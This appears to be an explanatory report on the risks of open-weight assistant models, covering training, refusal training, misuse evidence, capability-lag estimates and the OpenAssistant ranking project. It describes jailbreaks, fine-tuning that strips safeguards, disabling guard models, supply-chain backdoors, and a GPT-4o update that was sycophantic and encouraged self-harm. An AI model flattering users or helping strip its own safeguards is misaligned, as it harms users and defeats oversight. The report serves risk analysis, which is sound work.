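# The risks of open-weight assistant models and the safety work of open projects

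## What an open-weight assistant is and what its developer gives up

An open-weight assistant is a conversational AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most people instead use assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude as a service, which runs on computers under the developer's control. With DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen, a user can download the files once, run them on a private machine and never contact the company again. This suits researchers who want to look inside a model and firms that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. But the developer loses most of its ways to stop harmful use after release, and much of the safety work on open models is meant to make up for that loss.

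### How an assistant is made

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the network gave the actual next token and shifts every weight slightly to lower −log p. Predicting well requires facts as well as grammar, so a network that has to finish sentences about penicillin learns some pharmacology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining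 and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if copying out an exam paper. To make it answer, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, in this case conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. The developer then trains it on preferences. People, or another model standing in for them, rank several replies to the same message from best to worst. In the classic method, the developer uses these rankings to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

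Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually happens during these later steps. Some of the example conversations contain a request for help with, say, a fraud, followed by a polite refusal, and the rankings for such requests place the refusal above the compliant answer. This training changes how the model responds to a request but removes little of the knowledge it would need to answer.

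A developer can rerun the later steps of training without repeating pretraining. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, did this in the fall of 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the company's MiMo-V2.6-Pro reuses the previous version's base and adds much more reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone else who has a model's weights can also train them further, for purposes the developer did not choose.

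When training stops, the weights are fixed, and the developer saves them as files. Running the assistant takes only those files, a freely available program to do the arithmetic, and a computer with enough memory for the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Rounding them to four bits cuts that to about a quarter, which fits on a good home graphics card. The largest Chinese open model released between January and July 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. At two bytes each, those weights take up more than five terabytes and require a rack of data-center machines. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from the site, and those with over 100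 billion account for 1%.

### Open weights and open source

People often call all such models "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly refers to open weights. Specialists distinguish the two. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) defines a model as open-weight if anyone can download and run it, and as open source if the training data and code are also public, so that others can replicate or study the whole process. Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight models by this definition. Fewer models are open source, and most of those are research projects, such as Pythia from the EleutherAI collective and OLMo from the institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between because the company publishes much of the data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open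 Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition from the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source software licenses, and found that none supplied the account of the training data that the definition asks for.

Releasing only the weights limits how well outsiders can check a developer's safety work. They can test how the model behaves, but they cannot see what the developer removed from the training text or repeat the training with a different choice. The missing data and code matter much less to someone with bad intentions, who needs neither to run or fine-tune the model.

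Weights also come with a license. Lambert lists permissive licenses, such as MIT for DeepSeek and Apache 2.0 for Qwen, which allow almost any use. He also lists custom licenses that add conditions. Meta's Llama and Muse models carry acceptable-use policies, and Kimi K3 requires large businesses that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that much of this is untested in court. A license gives a developer grounds to sue a company it can identify, but it doesn't prevent the files from working for someone who ignores the terms.

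Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight assistants at the end of 2026. The leading names are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), and Xiaomi (MiMo). Amazon (2026) joined them on December 1 with a model named Ergo, and its list of rivals includes Mistral Large 4 from France and several American models: Meta's Muse Spark Open, Reflection's Beam, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI and Google, better known for closed models, publish smaller open ones as gpt-oss and Gemma. The best of the field is close behind the closed models, by 93 days in the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the estimate of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

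### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

Kimi K3.1 Pro has been both a hosted-only model and an open-weight one. When Willison tried it on October 23 (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), it ran only on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot had promised the full weights by November 4 and has since published them. Suppose a fraudster wants a model like this to write a hundred text messages that pose as a bank and coax customers into giving away their login codes.

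On a hosted service, the fraudster first needs an account, and the provider may have checked the fraudster's identity. A guard model, a separate classifier that looks for harmful content, can block the request before it reaches the assistant. If the request gets through, the assistant may refuse because of its refusal training. If the assistant complies, a guard model can block the reply. The provider can also keep logs, so there is a record even if the fraudster splits the job into innocent-looking pieces, and it can suspend the account once someone notices the pattern. If a trick works for many people, the provider can patch the model or the filters for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

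Providers differ in how much of this they do, and none of it is certain to work. Users find jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around a model's refusals, for both hosted and downloaded models, and a person who loses one account may open another. Still, the fraudster has to keep getting past several obstacles while the provider learns from its failures.

When a fraudster runs a downloaded copy of an assistant, the requests never leave the fraudster's own computer, so no provider can check an identity, keep a log or suspend an account. Developers sometimes publish a guard model, a separate filter, alongside the assistant. But the person running the assistant decides whether to switch the filter on, so it won't stop a fraudster who knows to leave it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as trivial to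 disable but still worth releasing, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and because companies can build them into their own products.

Refusal training carries over because its effects are in the weights, so an unmodified copy of the model may well refuse to write the messages. But the fraudster can tamper with the model, which means making any change to its parameters or internal workings, or use one that someone else has tampered with. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. In their view, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious.

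Many people use open-weight models without downloading anything, through a company that runs them as a service. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Ergo, for example, is available both on Amazon's own cloud platform and as files to run elsewhere. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights. A hosting company can filter and log traffic and suspend customers just as a closed developer can, but the model's developer has little say in whether it does, unless the developer is also the host. A customer turned away by one host can try another or download the files.

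### What cannot be taken back

Releasing a model's weights most weakens its developer's ability to patch or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered only as a service. Outside evaluations then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were soon downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have replaced the official files with corrected ones, but copies people had already downloaded would have kept working unchanged. Casper and colleagues do not report a comparable fault in gpt-oss, so the two cases show a difference in how OpenAI could respond to a fault,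 not that the open model was more dangerous.

Withdrawing a model still has some use. The UK AI Security Institute points out that stopping downloads can slow the model's spread, and that a developer can get people to stop using it sooner by offering a safer replacement. This seems plausible for ordinary users, who tend to move to newer, better models, but users who want the old model because of its fault have no reason to switch.

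*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse an open release. It concludes that developers should set stricter limits on an open model's capabilities before release, because safeguards on a hosted service can reduce some of the risk later, which is not possible after an open release. The safety group Concordia AI wrote the framework with the developer Z.ai, a notable co-author because it publishes its own strongest models.

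Several parties also tend to modify an open-weight model before it reaches users. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's fall survey, Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivative models, which are modified versions published by others. The earlier survey covered by 腾讯科技 found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another file format or adjusted for particular chips. A laboratory in Hangzhou might therefore release a model that an American chip company adapts, a volunteer compresses and a fourth party uses in a customer-service app. Casper and colleagues warn that any participant in such a chain can introduce harmful behavior, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger), and that it is hard to establish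 who is responsible when harm occurs. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to everything built on it, and that a repair reaches those later models only if their developers adopt it.

The original developer also sees little of this. A hosted provider can count its users and study their requests, although even it sees little of what they do with the replies. For open models, the public record consists largely of repositories and download counts. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models, but in the summer survey 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Anyone monitoring the popular files on that site would therefore have a fairly short list to watch, but would learn only which models people download and almost nothing about what they then ask the models to do.

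## How downloadable assistants are misused

Before an open-weight assistant can contribute to a crime, someone has to get it to cooperate and someone has to act on its answers. These can be different people who never meet. Tse and colleagues sort people who might misuse a frontier model into four tiers by what they can do to it. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single server with public tools. Professional teams have the engineers to retrain a whole model and build it into agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Well-resourced actors match an AI developer in expertise, data, money and computers.

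Tse and colleagues mainly emphasize how the tiers interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download, so the removal has to succeed only once. If a team spends $50,000 on it and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $5 per person, and none of them needs to know what the team did.

Model size limits misuse somewhat. Few people can run a model with trillions of weights, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a group with the hardware can run a modified model as a service and sell access. This has happened on a small scale. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described a chatbot for writing scam emails that was on sale in a criminal forum. It was built on GPT-J, an open model that EleutherAI had published two years earlier, and its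 subscribers needed no knowledge of machine learning.

Much of the writing about misuse describes tests and predictions, and the share that covers actual incidents varies widely by type of harm.

### Cyberattack, fraud and malware

Few attacks using an open-weight assistant have been publicly documented. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that arrived by email at government offices, sent task descriptions to a Qwen model and ran the commands it returned. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. Analysts could identify the model because the malware contained the calls to it. If the attackers had only used Qwen to help write ordinary malicious code, the code would probably have shown no sign of it.

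The next month the security company ESET reported finding what looked like the first AI-powered ransomware, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, so it counts as a test result rather than a case of actual misuse.

Fraud is probably the easiest misuse to carry out and the hardest to count. A small model on a home computer can write thousands of convincing fake bank texts. Tse and colleagues point out that a hosted provider can attach watermarks or other labels to its model's output, while someone running a private copy can leave them out. Victims, banks and phone companies therefore have little evidence of which model wrote a message, or whether a model wrote it at all.

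Tests give more evidence of what attackers could do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model released in June for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 single requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, which asks a model to build a working attack from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

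These results are consistent if the model reacts mainly to stated intent. Security staff also build attacks to test their own systems, so a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. Even an ordinary user may therefore not need a modified copy to misuse the model.

A model's willingness to help with an attack matters only to the extent that it has the skill to do so. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model attempted everything they asked but never achieved full control of the target on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. The evaluators also used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack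 has 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The evaluators conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The test network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded network.

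Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report tests on real software in which the later GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judge that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they work for Anthropic, a competitor, and rely on simulated attacks. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already expect this to reach real networks, and warned in June that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats (Uren, 2026).

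### Terrorism

Terrorists use AI assistants, but the evidence so far mostly concerns closed models. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), citing The New York Times, adds that Boko Haram militants mostly use closed models to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages. By July 2026, the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, with links to more than 70 deaths. The count covers AI tools in general and has no separate figure for open-weight models.

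The same nonprofit piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark that month. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused 57% of the requests outright. For another 15%, they warned about the danger but still supplied the content.

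Among models with their safeguards in place, the safer ones included both open and closed models. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best. Two other open-weight models in the sample, whose safeguards someone had removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Each prompt was tried once, with no follow-up, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the unmodified models than these results suggest. However, graders judged only the text of the answers, and a user with a helpful answer would still have more to do to carry out a successful attack.

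A larger run followed in the autumn. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model fails if it gives a single complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100, so a model that fails may still refuse nearly everything. Juelich notes that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office also got viable attack plans from the closed assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

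Forecasts differ on how much this will change terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, forecasts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper, Juelich and two others published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a larger attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI help may occur. The predictions are informed judgment about an event that had not happened when the paper came out.

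### Biological and chemical weapons

The evidence on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons comes almost entirely from tests, most of them written. In the terrorism pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about these weapons that went beyond publicly available information. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much it wrote, but did not check whether the answers were right.

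An assistant's correct answers may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet along with the leading assistants from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless stand-ins and together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a safety course but no protocols.

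The main measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

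The trial is good evidence that those models don't have a very large effect on such beginners, but only weak evidence about a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps as separate tasks, some simplified. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and join the steps together.

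The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. At the start, participants could choose among OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and other GPT-4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. None of these has open weights, but the companies switched off their safety classifiers for the study, which made the conditions more like using a downloaded model without filters. Open-weight models have since passed that level. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which appeared in December 2025, four months after the trial ended. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, such as wrong DNA sequences, and users may have become better at asking questions. Hong and colleagues, who did not test chemistry, advise against reading their result as a worst-case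 estimate.

### Sexual abuse material

The documented crimes mainly involve open image models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. The foundation examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal under UK law. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, calls open models the "tool of choice" for producing such images, because offenders can run them offline, where nobody moderates the content.

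These figures are about image models, so they do not measure the misuse of assistants that write text. They do show the whole path from a model's release to harm. Hosted image services block this material, and offenders have moved to models they can run privately and modify. The same could happen with assistants wherever hosted services refuse something that enough people want.

### Harm without ill intent

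An open-weight assistant can also hurt people when nobody intends harm. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. For example, a clinic might fine-tune an open model on thousands of conversations about appointments. The model would get better at booking, but it might respond less carefully when a patient mentions suicide. If the clinic tested only the bookings, it would have no reason to suspect this problem.

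Closed models can have faults like this too, but OpenAI could withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update for everyone at once. The original developer of the clinic's model doesn't know the clinic exists, and the clinic may not have anyone who can recognize the fault. Such harm is likely to be scattered across many small deployments, each with too few users for a pattern to show.

### How far open models trail closed ones

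The risk of misuse in cyberattacks and biology depends a good deal on how soon open models match the abilities of the best closed ones. Until they do, defenders have time to prepare while developers can still monitor and restrict those abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

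The two ends of that estimate come from different tests. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. On the same 32-step cyber range that AISI later used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

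CAISI combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from exam design that accounts for how hard each task is. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1, and a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10, or a chance of about 91%. CAISI's chart also shows an open model's lag, which is how many months earlier a closed model first reached the same score.

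The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, including Barry's separate estimate for cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The most recent range test is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). For CAISI and this last test, the lags below are the intervals between release dates.

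| Source and date | Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber score | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall score | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
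| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Open models | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months |

The spread must depend on the choice of tasks within a subject as well as on the subject itself. Epoch AI's figures fit the view that open models are weaker at hacking than in general, but CAISI's support the opposite.

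Part of the difference comes from whether a test is public. Developers can train toward a public benchmark, and its answers can leak into the training text. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. Z.ai reported that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote.

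The estimates also compare different things. Raschka counts only closed models that anyone can use, while CAISI's comparison includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders. Estimates can date a model from when a company first hosts it or from when it publishes the weights, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro was a month later. The test set-up also changes results slightly. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one.

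A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the biggest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen, which is much of why Kimi K3 was so far behind in July. By December, AISI judged that the time gap had stayed roughly the same, while downloadable models had become more skilled. The rise in skill is the more pressing finding for defenders. Neither finding matters much to victims of text-message scams, because models from years ago can already write the messages.

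### Why the record is thin

The provider of a closed model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds. Nobody holds such logs for a model on a private computer, so its developer cannot trace a particular misuse to a source, as Tse and colleagues note. Police may seize the computer, but usually after a crime has come to light in some other way, and the public learns of the model only if police look for it and report finding it. Public counts of AI misuse therefore overrepresent hosted services and are not evidence that downloaded models are safer.

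A lack of known cases can be weak evidence that a model has not been misused. Suppose each incident has an independent chance d of coming to light with the model correctly identified. The chance that n incidents produce no known case is then (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 1%, there is a 37% chance that a hundred incidents produce no known case. If d is 20%, that chance is only about 1% even for twenty incidents. No one knows the value of d for any of these harms, but it is probably very low for fraud and for help with writing malware.

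By the same formula, a lack of reported cases is stronger evidence when a harm is hard to hide. A large biological attack would draw investigators from many countries, so the fact that none has been traced to an open-weight assistant is some evidence. That evidence weakens with each new generation of models because it comes from years when the models were less capable.

Evidence collected from users themselves avoids much of this bias. Interviews such as Juelich's can reveal the use of an offline model as easily as a hosted one, if people remember what they used and are willing to say, but very few such interviews exist.

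## Ranking replies: the OpenAssistant example

The only restraints sure to come with a downloaded assistant are those its developer trained into the weights. Much of that training depends on preference rankings of replies, and companies usually keep those rankings private. In 2023, OpenAssistant, a volunteer project supported by the nonprofit LAION, published nearly everything: its messages, rankings, contributor rules, code and finished models.

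*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The models are obsolete, but later projects still use parts of the data, and outsiders can use the record to trace a ranking from the volunteer who made it to the training of an assistant.

### Building a conversation tree

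The volunteers worked on a website that gave them one small task at a time, so the project could use work even from someone who left after five minutes. Together they completed more than 625,000 tasks.

A conversation began when a volunteer wrote a prompt, the opening message from an imagined user. Other volunteers then checked whether it was spam or broke the rules. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project used a lottery to choose which to continue. When the project published the data, 52,159 of its 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still in the lottery.

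Volunteers wrote both the user and assistant messages for the winning prompts. Writing as the assistant took the most effort because the rules required volunteers to check facts and banned them from pasting in answers from ChatGPT. Several people could answer the same prompt, and others could follow up on each answer, so the messages formed a tree. Any path from the opening prompt to a later message is called a thread and reads like an ordinary conversation.

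One English tree starts with a request for a short introduction to monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Three volunteers wrote answers. Under one answer, someone told the assistant to explain monopsony to a dog. Under another, someone asked what regulators could do about the problem and got three replies, one of them about computer code.

Volunteers labelled each reply for spam and rule-breaking, and could score it on five-point scales for qualities such as politeness and creativity. The project used some of these labels to remove messages. Volunteers then ranked the remaining replies by dragging them into order. The rules were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, mark down replies that lacked a necessary warning, and ignore length. An "I don't know" reply belonged below a correct one and above an incorrect one. The reply about computer code ranked last of the three in its group.

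### Merging several rankings into one

Volunteers often disagreed about the order, but the project needed a single ranking to train on, so it used a voting method called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. For every pair of replies, a program counts how many people preferred each one. It sorts these results from the strongest preference to the weakest and accepts them one at a time, skipping any that contradict the order set by those already accepted. The accepted results give the final order.

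Suppose seven people rank replies A, B and C. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, and B beats C by the same margin, but C beats A by four to three, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The program accepts A over B and B over C, skips C over A because it has the smallest majority, and returns the order A, B, C.

The project's published settings called for only three rankings of each set of replies. If those rankings produce a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each preference wins by two to one, so the final order depends on which pair the program takes first. The merged order also leaves out the margins, so the reward model can't distinguish a unanimous win from a win by a single vote.

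The project counted a tree as complete once it had all its messages and had been through moderation. The 10,968 complete trees average about eight messages each. The exported files give each message's text, language, labels and place in the tree, and each ranked reply's position in the ranking. Most messages are in English or Spanish. Spanish is so common because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized the project.

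### How rankings train a reward model

A reward model usually starts as a language model. The developer replaces its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number, r. The new model reads a conversation and outputs r as a score for the last reply.

Training uses pairs of replies to the same message. For each pair, the training program computes

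loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first reply. If the preferred reply scores one point higher, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is about 2.7 times as large in the second case, where the model ranks the replies in the wrong order.

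A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the program averages the loss over them. Suppose people ranked three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and a partly trained reward model scores them 1, 0 and 1. The model has A and B in the right order (loss 0.31), B and C in the wrong order (1.31), and A and C tied (0.69). The average loss is 0.77, and training would push hardest to lower C's score.

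The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the loss unchanged. No particular score therefore marks a reply as good or safe. A high score means that the model predicts people will prefer the reply to lower-scoring ones.

### Using the scores

The simplest use is to have the assistant write several replies, score them all and keep the best. This can happen while a user waits, though the assistant has to generate every reply. It can also produce training data. Anthropic collected part of its public data on helpfulness this way in 2022, according to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). With an open-weight model, whoever runs the assistant can leave out the selection step at answer time, just as they can leave out a guard model.

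In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAssistant used proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token, it subtracted a penalty proportional to log(p_new / p_old) from the score, where p_old and p_new are the probabilities the assistant gave the token before and during this stage. Without such a penalty, the assistant can drift toward strange text that the reward model overrates.

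The results were mixed. On a version of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 979 to 1068 in a chatbot contest judged by language models, but lowered its coding test score from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the rankings were partly to blame. OpenAI had trained the reward model for its earlier InstructGPT on rankings of the assistant's own replies, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that people had written. A reward model trained mostly on human mistakes may be bad at detecting a language model's mistakes, such as fluent descriptions of books that don't exist. The project planned to test this explanation but had not done so when the paper came out.

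### Ranking can only choose from what is there

Suppose a fraudster asks for text messages that pose as a bank, the assistant writes four replies, and a perfect reward model picks a harmless one whenever there is one. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, all four are harmful with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 cases. If each has a 90% chance, the probability is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Writing sixteen replies would reduce that to 19%, but would take about four times as much computation.

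Even this is too simple, because replies from the same model to the same request are not independent. For example, an assistant might always refuse 90% of harmful requests and always comply with the other 10%. On average, 10% of its replies would still be harmful, but all four replies would be harmful for one request in ten, a thousand times as often as in the first calculation. Real assistants are somewhere between this case and full independence.

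Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can only reinforce replies the assistant produces. If the assistant refuses a certain kind of request once in a million tries, there will hardly ever be a refusal to reward. So developers usually fine-tune the assistant on written examples of refusals first.

Something close to the invented example happened in Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two, and the other counted as the preferred, "harmless" reply. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of these preferred replies, a tenth of the total, and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Another 44.5% avoided harm only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. Only 11.8%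 refused for safety reasons or gave a helpful explanation of the danger.

The crowdworkers had followed their instructions, but often neither reply was good. Chehbouni and colleagues did the labelling themselves, so another team might draw the line between harmful and acceptable differently, but that would be unlikely to make most of the replies acceptable.

The damage such pairs do depends on how a developer uses them. A reward model learns only that one reply was less bad than the other, which is true. But some recipes first fine-tune the assistant to imitate every preferred reply, which also trains it to write the harmful ones. Chehbouni and colleagues used such a recipe in their experiments because earlier work had reported that its training algorithm did better than others on this dataset.

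### What the volunteers' rules did to refusals

OpenAssistant told volunteers who played the user not to write jailbreaks or requests that the assistant could only refuse, although such prompts are the most direct source of refusal examples. A volunteer who followed these rules would not have typed the fraudster's request, so nobody would have written a refusal to it or ranked that refusal above a batch of convincing bank messages.

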